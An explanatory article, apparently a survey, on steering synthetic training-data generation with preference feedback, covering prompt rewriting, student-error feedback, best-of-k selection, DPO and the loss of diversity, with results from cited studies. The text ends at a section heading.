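# Steering synthetic training-data generation with preference feedback

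## What does it mean to steer synthetic data with preferences?

Synthetic data consists of training examples produced by a model rather than collected from people or the world. One model, the generator, writes or draws the examples, and another, the student, trains on them. The student may be a smaller model, a specialist, or the generator's own successor. Steering synthetic data with preferences means using judgements such as "this output is better than that one" to decide what goes into the training set. People or AI systems can make these judgements. Developers hope to use these judgements to fill gaps in ordinary data, such as rare diseases, regional dialects and languages with little written material online.

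### Why developers generate data, and what a generator leaves out

The most obvious reason to use synthetic data is its low cost. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States, between May and August 2024. One participant produced expert-level mathematics and science problems without hiring mathematicians or scientists. Another had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but faced no such deadline for the synthetic version. The low cost also makes larger datasets possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how public fine-tuning datasets (collections used to train a finished language model further) grew from 52,000 examples in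 Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to more than a million.

Developers also want to control how often each kind of case appears in the data. A generator can produce rare cases more often than they occur in the world. *SynGP500* (2025), a set of 500 invented medical notes for Australian general practice, takes its conditions from the curriculum used to train doctors, so it can include diseases that few patients have. Its creators had not yet tested whether this helps a model handle rare conditions better.

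Without such direction, a language model produces common patterns often and rare ones seldom, because it draws each next word from a probability distribution. If it writes in a certain dialect once in 1,000 outputs on average, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of that dialect. Developers also tend to send each request in a fresh session with no record of earlier answers, so nothing steers the model away from what it has already written.

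Lingo and Chhajer (2026) measured this repetition in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions, cleared the conversation, and repeated this 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The same procedure gave 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the differences suggest that repetition depends heavily on the subject. Asking for different attributes each time, such as a new topic or tone, helps only in part. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that data made this way was still less diverse than real data.

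Researchers disagree about how narrow the output is, which matters for steering. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. They found the river in 80.5% of 750 responses, so the concentration is real, but the responses also contained 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. They also found that changing the prompt raised the measured variety.

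Choosing among a generator's outputs can't yield an idea the generator never produces, so a long tail of rare ideas gives feedback more to choose from. But the tail is thinner than it looks, because much of it came from five models that offered several metaphors per response. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 never appeared in a response that settled on one.

The standard approach does little for such rare cases. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that most methods generate a large pool and then filter out low-quality samples. They distinguish quality (how correct the data is for a target task) from diversity (how much ground it covers) and complexity (how difficult it is). They conclude that quality mainly helps a student on cases that resemble its training data, while diversity mainly helps on cases that do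 not. Filtering for quality alone cannot add missing cases, and it may remove some of the few unusual ones.

### Preferences as a product and as a signal

"Synthetic preference data", in which the preferences themselves are generated, can be confused with synthetic data steered by preferences. A preference pair is two outputs for the same request, one of them marked as preferred. Developers often generate such pairs to train a model on comparisons. For example, *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a synthetic training set of 11,346 pairs, built to teach a model to score tutors' replies.

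Steering synthetic data with preferences means using them to decide what the generator makes or what the developer keeps. The finished dataset may contain no preference pairs. For example, a developer might generate eight versions of a dialogue, keep the best one and delete the rest. The dataset then contains only ordinary training examples, but their content still depends on the developer's preferences.

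Conversely, preference data can be made without preference judgements. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the "preferred" answer in each pair from a large Qwen 3 model and the "rejected" one from a very small model of the same family. The label depends on which model wrote the answer, so no one needs to compare the two. A simple way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the training set would contain different examples without the judgements.

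The two do meet in practice, since pairs can train a scoring model that later selects other data.

### Where feedback can act

Feedback can change what the developer asks for. In Lingo and Chhajer's system, software rewrites the prompt before every batch. It lists the ten most recent ideas as off limits, names crowded areas to avoid, and at regular intervals directs the generator to the categories with the fewest entries. One prompt showed 47 ideas for "biodegradable films" and two for "thermal regulation", so it directed the generator to thermal regulation. This feedback is mostly a count, but the software could add a judge's opinion of the last batch to the prompt in the same way.

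In **selection**, the generator produces several candidates for one request, a judge or a scoring model ranks them, and the developer keeps the top ones as training data. This is curation, usually called rejection sampling when the kept outputs are used to train the model that wrote them. Selection needs no access to the generator's internals, but it can only keep what the generator writes. For the dialect that appears in one in 1,000 outputs, the chance that at least one of eight candidates uses it is 0.8%. Repeatedly keeping the top-ranked candidates also tends to reduce variety.

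Preference feedback can be used to **train the generator**, changing its parameters so that it tends to produce the favoured kind of output. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a question-writing model starts as a copy of the student model and proposes several candidate questions for each instruction. A frozen copy of the student answers each question, and a frozen teacher model makes predictions on the same answer. Each question's reward depends on the two models' predictions, the length of the answer and the diversity of the batch. The training step updates only the question-writing model.

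Real systems mix these approaches. *Optimsyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator fixed and trains a separate model to write the generator's instructions, so training changes the request.

### Where the feedback comes from

The feedback source is the person or model that judges the outputs. People are the original source, but they are expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. This price gap explains the popularity of AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare outputs or score them against written criteria. A reward model is trained on many past judgements, by people or by AI, and gives any new output a numerical score. The tastes in those judgements can pass through the reward model into the data.

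The main alternative to preference feedback is to replace judgement with a measured effect on the student. Fan and colleagues use data influence, which is how much training on an example changes the student's error. Measuring it exactly would take a training run per example, so they estimate it by checking whether the parameter update from a synthetic example points in a direction that also lowers the student's error on held-out questions. In their analysis, synthetic examples could closely resemble real ones in content and still differ widely in influence. Preferences enter only through the choice of held-out questions, so if those contain no dialect, using dialect won't raise an example's measured influence.

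Preference judging and data generation developed separately. Researchers first used human comparisons to train agents in control problems, then applied them to language models from 2019. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Self-Instruct provided a method for generating data, in which a language model adds new tasks to a small set written by humans. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, combined judging and generation. A model criticised and revised its own answers against a list of written principles, and the revised answers became training data. Then a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those choices became preference pairs. The first stage is steering in the sense used here, while the second produces preference data as its output.

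### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only that one output beat another. To score an output that nobody has compared with anything, developers need a rule that links comparisons to numbers. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every output a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers output $A$ to output $B$ at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

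Suppose two synthetic dialogues have scores of 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so a judge should pick the first dialogue about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training fits the reward model's scores to the recorded choices. For each pair, it reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ is the rejected one. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the dialogue with the higher score. It is 1.31 if the judge picked the other, and training then changes the scores more.

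A single score does not show whether disagreement among judges is noise or a minority's consistent preference. A 73% preference for the first of two dialogues can come from 100 judges who each choose it 73% of the time, or from 73 who always choose it and 27 who always choose the second. The fitted scores are identical in both cases.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), released in May 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains a language model on the pairs themselves. When that language model is the generator, DPO is a way of steering through training. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$ for request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training. Write $d(y)$ for the logarithm of the first probability divided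 by the second, so that $d(y)$ is positive when training has made the output likelier. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_c) - d(y_r)\,]\big).$$

The method measures how much likelier the chosen output has become relative to the reference model, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected output, and trains the model to increase the difference. If training starts from the reference model, neither output's probability has changed yet, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

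The formula follows from the older goal of learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The best possible solution to that problem is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ and inserting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss. $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs in a pair and cancels, which is fortunate, because computing it would mean summing over every possible output.

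The same solution gives a rough estimate of how much preferences could raise the probability of a rare output. Suppose a generator writes one standard-language answer 1,000 times as often as its dialect version. To become equally likely, the dialect version needs a reward lead of $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the lead is 0.69, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that judges prefer the dialect version two times out of three. This calculation describes the theoretical optimum and assumes that someone had both versions to compare.

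In practice, as Lambert explains, DPO often widens the gap between the two outputs by lowering the probability of both, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability goes to other outputs, possibly ones that no judge ever saw.

### Steering by hand

Most of this can also be done informally. Among the practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed, those who used open-ended prompts, such as asking the generator to play a persona, rewrote the prompt repeatedly when the output disappointed them. This is a form of preference feedback in which a person judges the output and changes the request, usually without recording the judgement. Practitioners mostly checked the output by "eyeballing" examples. One participant wanted prompts reflecting a range of social and cultural identities but found that every response was about tacos, because a single example mentioning Mexican food had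 slipped into the instructions and overridden the rest.

A reviewer can spot a problem like the tacos by eye, but this works less well when the data describes a population the reviewer doesn't know. Many participants found that generated data depicted small groups poorly, and one had no clear indicator of whether the data reflected underrepresented groups at all. The sample is small, American and mostly concerned with text, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is across the industry, but the participants described it as ordinary work.

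Fan and colleagues describe much the same routine among developers who write criteria for a generator. The developers write the criteria, generate data, train a student model on it, inspect the result, and guess what to change. Fan and colleagues complain that when the student's performance changes, a person cannot reliably tell which criteria were responsible.

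## How can feedback change what a generator is asked for?

Several research systems automate reviewing a disappointing batch and rewriting the prompt. They change the generator's instructions without training the generator, so they also work with commercial models whose weights outsiders can't access. In most of these systems, the feedback is a judgement about what the next batch should contain, not a comparison of two outputs. That judgement can be based on the data generated so far, the student's errors, a set of good examples or a list written in advance.

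### Asking for what the dataset lacks

*Data Advisor* (2024) describes an early version of the loop, built for safety training. The goal was a set of harmful requests paired with harmless replies. Self-Instruct, the older method, doesn't keep track of the dataset as a whole, so its output can pile up requests about violence and contain none about privacy. The newer method adds an advisor, which is a language model that works as follows:

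1. Developers write principles for the dataset. Here the principles called for diversity and wide coverage of safety issues.
2. The advisor keeps a running summary. The full dataset would soon be too long to read, so the advisor gets only the previous summary and the category of the newest example. If the category is new, it adds a line of at most five words.
3. The advisor gets the summary with the question "What category is not covered in this list?" and names one, such as cyberbullying.
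4. The generator gets a few earlier examples and the named gap, and writes new requests about it, such as one about spreading rumours online.

The 10,000 examples took about 1,000 rounds of ten requests each. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the requests, and a safety-trained Llama 2 model wrote the replies.

The researchers then trained three 7-billion-parameter models on this data, mixed with 9,000 ordinary instruction examples, and repeated the training with 10,000 requests from Self-Instruct. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, judged the models' replies. On CatQA, a test of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, between 26.4% and 47.3% of the three models' replies were safe before this training. Self-Instruct data raised the share by 41.5 points on average, and *Data Advisor* data by 51.6. On BeaverTails, a similar test with 700 questions, the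 gains were 26.7 and 31.3 points. Models trained on *Data Advisor* data also scored 1.6 points higher than those trained on Self-Instruct data on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, so the extra safety didn't reduce ability.

It is less clear how much of this came from finding real gaps. The advisor updated 84% of the summaries correctly, and 75% of the gaps it named were new. That share fell only slightly, from 77% in the first 500 rounds to 71% in the last 500. But the novelty check compared key words, and the advisor was prompted to avoid words already on the list, so some of the novelty is probably just new wording. Round 28 produced "Spatiotemporal Manipulation" and round 453 "Conceptual Discombobulation", which are hard to picture as gaps in a safety dataset. But round 725 produced "Threat to Linguistic Diversity", with a request for ways to wipe out a minority language,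 a topic that earlier safety datasets rarely cover.

The summary also lists categories without counting them. Once cyberbullying is on the list, nothing in the summary prompts the advisor to name it again, even if it has few examples. Lingo and Chhajer's system avoids this problem by using category counts.

### Asking for what the student gets wrong

A dataset can cover a topic thoroughly and still teach the student nothing if the student has already mastered that topic. Measuring the student addresses this problem directly, and is the main alternative to preference feedback. *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) provides a test bed for this approach. In each round, the student takes a test, an agent running on GPT-4o uses the results to plan new training examples, a generator writes them, and the student trains on them.

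The agent received the results in one of three forms. In the simplest, it read the student's individual answers and decided what data would help. In another, a language model sorted the test questions into skills, so the agent saw the errors grouped by skill. In the most structured form, each skill was a tree of subskills, and the agent could either add subskills ("Algebra" might gain "Polynomial Factorization") or change the amount of data for each existing one.

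Khan and colleagues also ran each version without feedback to measure its effect. In these runs, random training questions replaced the student's errors, and the agent with the skill tree chose between its two actions at random. The table gives the student's gain in percentage points, first with feedback and then without.

| What the agent received | GQA (questions about images) | MATH (competition problems) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Average |
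|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | +3.72 / −0.70 | +7.66 / +4.00 | +2.41 / 0.00 | +4.60 / +1.10 |
| Errors sorted by skill | +4.00 / −0.70 | +3.70 / +4.00 | +1.75 / 0.00 | +3.15 / +1.10 |
| Skill tree | +5.58 / +5.35 | +3.12 / +1.37 | +1.25 / 0.00 | +3.32 / +2.24 |

The raw answers helped most, adding 3.5 points on average. Sorting them by skill helped less, and on MATH the sorted errors did slightly worse than no feedback. For image questions, the skill tree worked almost as well without feedback, which suggests that most of the gain there came from spreading the data over many subskills. In programming, no version without feedback improved the student.

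When Khan and colleagues replaced the skills the model had inferred for the image questions with skills that people had annotated, the gain rose from 4.00 to 8.84 points, a larger difference than feedback made anywhere in the table. The agent also needs to be capable. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the average gain from individual answers fell from 4.60 points to 0.77.

On MATH, with the skill tree, skills that were rare in the training data improved less than common ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fill gaps this way. Khan and colleagues suggest that rare skills may also be scarce in the data the agent produces, or harder to write good questions for. The result covers only one student model and one subject, but it is consistent with the trouble generators have with rare cases in general.

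Yeo, Jeon and colleagues took the same idea further in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026), they optimized the generator's prompt until the student failed. They first turned word problems into short programs made of variables and equations. Starting from the prompt "Modify this program", the generator altered a program, a solver computed the correct answer, and the generator turned the result back into a word problem for the student. If the student got it right, or if the problem was too long or badly formed, an AI evaluator wrote a criticism, and another model used it to revise the prompt. After a few steps, the prompts included requirements such as fractions and multi-step solutions.

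The gains were modest. A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 44.6% on seven benchmarks before training. Training on 1,500 existing problems with one algorithm raised the average to 51.1%. Adding problems from the unoptimized prompt raised it to 53.1%, while adding problems from the optimized prompts instead raised it to 54.3%. With another algorithm, the student averaged 52.6% with the unoptimized prompt and 54.7% with the optimized ones. Optimizing the prompts thus added 1.2 points with the first algorithm and 2.1 with the second, but much of this comes from one benchmark, the AIME 2024 competition, where each problem is worth 3.33 points. The students trained with unoptimized prompts solved none of its problems, and those trained with optimized prompts solved two. Without AIME, the advantage shrinks to 0.3 and 1.4 points.

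When Yeo and colleagues optimized a prompt that edits the word problems directly, the average rose by 0.1 points with one algorithm and fell by 0.7 with the other. But converting the problems to programs clearly increased variety. When the generator edited the text of a problem about Liza buying butter for cookies, every variant kept Liza and the butter, whereas editing the program produced variants with new people and objects.

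Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-Geo*, started with 108 geometry problems and used the student's failures to create more. When every attempt at a problem fails, a much larger model diagnoses the mistake and edits the code that draws the diagram. In one example, the student assumed a triangle was right-angled and overlooked a given angle of 60°. The larger model added a point to the figure so that solving the new problem required that angle. The student's average score on five benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 49.1%. The best of five existing geometry datasets, with about four times as many examples, raised it to 46.7%.

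Student failure is an ambiguous signal, though. Yeo and colleagues warn that if a student makes odd mistakes, the optimization may favor problems that trigger those mistakes over problems that are harder in a useful way. Both methods also need a way to verify answers automatically, such as a solver for equations. No solver can check whether a dialogue sounds like the dialect it is meant to represent.

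### Guessing at errors that nobody has seen

A student's errors reveal only failures on questions someone thought to ask. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) tried to find other failures. They studied wrong answers that text classifiers give with at least 65% confidence. Such errors tend to cluster in "blind spots", so an explanation of one error may predict others.

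To find a classifier's errors, Lippmann and colleagues had software change words or letters in a text without changing its meaning. In one film review, "haphazard" became "thoughtless". In a step called abstraction, a person or GPT-3.5 then used both versions to propose a hypothesis about why the classifier failed, for instance that the new adjective suggests a lack of care rather than a lack of skill. In the next step, extrapolation, the person or model proposed a different cause that could produce errors nobody had found yet. The hypotheses led to new labelled examples, which added 2% to the training data, half from abstraction and half from extrapolation.

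For comparison, they also simply corrected the labels of known errors and added those texts to the training data. The table sums their counts of confident errors across two classifiers and two kinds of text alteration.

| Task | Before | Known errors relabelled | Examples from GPT-3.5 | Examples from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 2,482 | 2,354 | 2,046 | 1,504 |
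| Is a film review positive? (IMDB) | 5,266 | 4,876 | 3,982 | 4,290 |
| Language inference (QNLI) | 6,351 | 5,488 | 4,913 | 6,134 |

Hypotheses from GPT-3.5 beat relabelling on all three tasks, while accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed. People did far better than GPT-3.5 on the task of judging whether sentences mean the same, but hardly helped on language inference, which several participants had misunderstood. Lippmann and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 reduced errors by an average of 22.4% and people by 15.8%, but nearly half of all the errors came from language inference. If each of the twelve combinations of task, classifier and alteration counts equally, the averages are about 23% and 22%. The 168 participants cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 cost $46.

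The new examples mixed both kinds of hypothesis, so these totals can't show whether extrapolation found new blind spots or the results came mostly from abstraction. In the clearest case of a judge seeing something GPT-3.5 missed, one participant drew on general knowledge to notice that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turns a date into a Bible reference.

### Taking the request from good examples or a catalogue

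Developers can also start from data they already like. Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, took 1,000 carefully chosen instruction-answer pairs from the LIMA dataset. For each pair, GPT-4o mini wrote notes on what made the instruction useful, including its subject and the skills it requires, and on what made the answer good or could improve it. The instruction notes were then used to write new instructions, some on the same subject and some needing the same skills. The answer notes were used to revise the new answers, and the model could ignore any notes that didn't fit.

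The usual method, sample-level feedback, means critiquing every new answer separately. For 10,000 new examples, that would have taken 11,000 rounds of feedback. Reference-Level Feedback, the proposed alternative, took 1,000. The whole dataset cost less than $20 to generate.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. The model's win rate was 22.9% before training and 32.5% after training on the 1,000 originals alone. With 10,000 new examples that used only the instruction notes, it was 39.0%. Criticizing each answer separately raised it to 42.9%, and using the answer notes instead raised it to 44.0%. The difference between these last two is smaller than the standard error of about 1.7 points. The gap was larger on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, where separate criticism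 scored 30.8% and the answer notes scored 35.9%. So the notes seem to work at least as well as separate criticism, with far fewer judgements. It is harder to tell how much the instruction notes contribute, because this comparison doesn't include a run with 10,000 new examples generated without feedback.

The method is limited by its examples. If none of the 1,000 originals uses a dialect, the generator has no dialect to copy. Mehri and colleagues also expect the output to become repetitive if a developer generates too much from the same originals.

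A catalogue can supply topics that a generator would not produce on its own or from a small set of examples. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the official list of undergraduate subjects at Chinese universities, which has 816 entries in 12 disciplines. For each subject, a model proposes types of question, writes prompts for them, and checks that each prompt is complete and answerable. AI judges compare answers to each prompt, but their preferences only label the finished data. The results don't change the list, and the preferences don't affect the next request.

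When GPT-4o judged answers on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, all five models tested scored higher after training on 19,840 examples from this process than after training on BELLE-SFT, a Chinese dataset about 180 times as large. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 6.45 with the smaller dataset and 4.88 with BELLE-SFT. The advantage was less consistent when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. Llama-3.1-8B scored the same with both datasets, and Gemma-2-9B scored slightly higher with BELLE-SFT. The answers in the two datasets also came from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the catalogue's effect. Jin and colleagues say the reasons for the improvement remain unclear.

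The catalogue also shows how a gap can arise before generation starts. Jin and colleagues kept nearly every subject outside foreign languages and literatures, a discipline that includes many languages with little available text. They count 104 subjects in that discipline and kept 12: the top nine languages, linguistics, translation and Business English. Even a generator that follows this list perfectly will produce nothing for the other 92, and no later step would flag them as missing.

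### Can a judge name a gap that is not on its list?

All these methods need a person or model to identify what is missing, and the information that judge starts with limits what it can identify. In *Data Advisor*, the advisor works only with categories of harm, so its summary would be the same if every request were in standard English.

*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interview to help developers write a better list of subgoals. A developer states a goal, such as answering medical questions, and a language model asks which specialties matter or what safety warnings the answers need. The model turns the replies into subgoals. An AI judge then scores every training example against every subgoal and explains each score. The explanations for low scores become instructions for a generator.

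To test the scoring, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues deleted certain topics from existing datasets. When they removed the cardiology questions from a medical dataset, the score for cardiology fell by 26% and the score for clinical reasoning by less than 1%. In all six such tests, the score for the deleted topic fell most. However, they had written the subgoals themselves, and cardiology was already on the list. The tests therefore show that the judge can detect missing data on a subgoal that is already listed. They acknowledge that a poor initial description of the goal can limit what their method detects.

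Their evidence that synthetic data then fills the gaps is weaker. They trained a model to summarize financial reports and had an AI judge score the summaries from 1 to 5. Training on the original 9,216 examples gave a score of 3.77. Keeping only the 4,375 that fitted the subgoals gave 4.12, and adding 2,209 synthetic examples to those gave 4.20. But when they scored ten types of input separately, the synthetic examples raised one score, left three unchanged and lowered six. Most of the improvement seems to have come from removing the examples that didn't fit the subgoals.

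*Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption most directly, again by measuring the student rather than asking for preferences. Its system, EvoSyn, creates practice tasks for agents that use software tools, for example to change a flight. It starts with a list of factors the generator can vary, such as the type of request. An agent that keeps failing at refunds may be struggling with arithmetic, but if arithmetic isn't on the list, the system can only request more refund tasks.

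After each round of training, a language model reads the student's failures. If a listed factor explains them, the system shifts more of the next batch towards it. If none does, the model can propose a new factor. The new factor must be supported by evidence from the failures, differ from the existing factors, have a limited set of values and be something the generator can control. On the CAR-Bench benchmark, the first round of failures came mostly from tasks that required many changes to the system's state, so the model added the number of state changes as a factor. The next failures came from tasks that required looking up a lot of information, so it added the number of lookups.

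Without access to the failures, the same kind of model proposed six plausible factors, but neither of these two. With access, it found both. This perfect score is close to automatic, because the factors counted as correct were the ones that the system with feedback went on to adopt. One of the six rejected factors might also have helped.

The effect on the student is better evidence. After the first batch, the student's success rate was 60.7%. Two more rounds from that same starting point raised it to 61.3% with a fixed approach and to 72.6% with the revised list and budget. On a second benchmark, with airline tasks, the full system reached 71.3%, compared with 66.0% without feedback from the student.

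Measured failures can therefore add new items to the list, which a language model working from the list alone didn't do here. But Yang and colleagues took the failures from a set of test tasks in the same environment. A type of task missing from that set produces no failures, so the feedback gives the system no basis for adding it.

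## How can preferences decide which outputs are kept without losing variety?

Better instructions still leave a developer with outputs of uneven quality. The simplest form of selection is best-of-$k$, which keeps only the highest-scoring of $k$ candidates. For a request $x$, candidates $y_1, \dots, y_k$ and a scoring function $f$, the kept output is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} f(x, y_i).$$

A program that measures some property of the text can supply the score, as can the usual feedback sources. The highest-scoring outputs often resemble one another, whatever the source of the score.

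### How much does choosing the best candidate change a student?

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) tested the rule with automatic measurements of text instead of preferences, which makes its effect easy to check. Their students were Llama 2 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. In one version, Llama 2 wrote ten candidates for each prompt, and in another, five different models wrote the candidates. The researchers built separate datasets from the longest candidates, those with the most varied vocabulary, and the least toxic.

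Training on any synthetic data changes a student, so they also trained students on candidates picked at random from the same pool. The table gives each student's scores before training, after training on random candidates, and after training on the best ones. The toxicity score reflects the most toxic of several continuations of a prompt, and lower is better.

| Source of candidates | Student | Vocabulary: before / random / best | Toxicity: before / random / best |
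|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 56.4 / 63.1 / 72.9 | 71.7 / 68.1 / 50.7 |
| Llama 2 | Mixtral | 55.5 / 67.7 / 79.4 | 65.2 / 70.3 / 43.2 |
| Five models | Llama 2 | 56.4 / 53.8 / 60.9 | 71.7 / 70.5 / 42.7 |
| Five models | Mixtral | 55.5 / 55.9 / 64.2 | 65.2 / 72.6 / 42.5 |

Selection clearly reduced toxicity, by 21 to 29 points, while random candidates changed it little or made it worse. About half of Mixtral's vocabulary gain with Llama 2's candidates came from the training itself rather than from selection. Selection also doesn't explain the increase in length, because Llama 2's answers grew from 196 to 326 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it trained on the longest answers from the five models, but to 344 when it trained on random ones.

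The vocabulary score also applies to one text at a time, so it doesn't measure the variety of a whole dataset. A dataset of answers with rich vocabulary could still cover only a few topics. When asked which nation first put astronauts on the moon, a student model's answer scored 28 before training and 56 afterwards. Both answers credit the United States, but the later one adds details about the launch. The toxicity score has a similar weakness, since one of the improved outputs was a refusal to continue the text.

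Shimabucoro and colleagues also varied the size of the pool, giving Llama 2 the best of 5, 10 or 25 candidates. Larger pools increased the gain in vocabulary but not in length.

### What can extra candidates find?

Suppose a generator produces the wanted kind of output with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance that $k$ candidates include at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 2%, ten candidates include at least one 18% of the time, and fifty do 64% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 149 candidates per request. It takes 2,995 for a dialect that appears once in 1,000 outputs, and no number is enough for a dialect that never appears.

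The judge must also rank the wanted output first. With ten candidates, a judge who always favours the wanted kind raises its share of the dataset from 2% to 18%. An indifferent judge leaves it at 2%. A judge who always ranks it last keeps it only when all ten candidates are of that kind, which almost never happens. Adding candidates therefore strengthens the effect of the judge's preference, whether for or against the wanted kind.

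### What if the candidates are too alike?

The calculation assumes that the developer draws each candidate separately, as most do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied the preferences that this practice hides. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, people can still choose a favourite, but their choices can't show that some of them wanted a religious reply.

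To find out how much people differ, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, two expressing opposite values and one balanced, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default reply. Most of the prepared responses varied along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. These dimensions contrast traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, with secular-rational ones, and survival values, such as economic and physical security, with self-expression.

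People within each country differed widely on both dimensions. Almost all of the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the range of their responses covered only 41% of people's preference scores. These scores exclude every case where someone chose the Llama reply, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Including those choices shifts people's preferences towards self-expression, though they remain balanced between traditional and secular values. So a developer who kept the most popular response would often keep the default one, even when people's preferences vary.

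When a model wrote four responses separately, at least one of them expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, did not reliably bring in different values.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". This raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%, and of survival values to 53%. Generating responses separately would take about 23 candidates to produce the same increase for traditional values if every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, and more if some prompts hardly ever did.

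They then tested whether models could learn a particular set of values from each kind of candidate. They used prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset whose responses came from 21 models. A GPT-4o judge picked the response closest to the target value, and they trained models on those choices using several methods. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the trained model's win rates against the original for Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO after ordinary fine-tuning. A rate of 50% means the training made no difference.

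| Target value | Separate responses, one model | Separate responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

One model asked for four different answers thus produced better candidates than 21 models answering separately. The advantage was smaller for some other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning towards secular-rational values reached only 55% to 57% even with the new candidates. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from each set of candidates, but not whether people with those values would prefer the trained model.

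The researchers used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. At least ten people chose a response for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether a split vote reflects groups with consistently different preferences, which a single score would hide.

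The prompt works because the model can already express these values but doesn't by default. The same may not be true of a dialect. If the generator writes the dialect badly, asking for four different answers will probably produce one bad imitation.

### Why does keeping the top score narrow a dataset?

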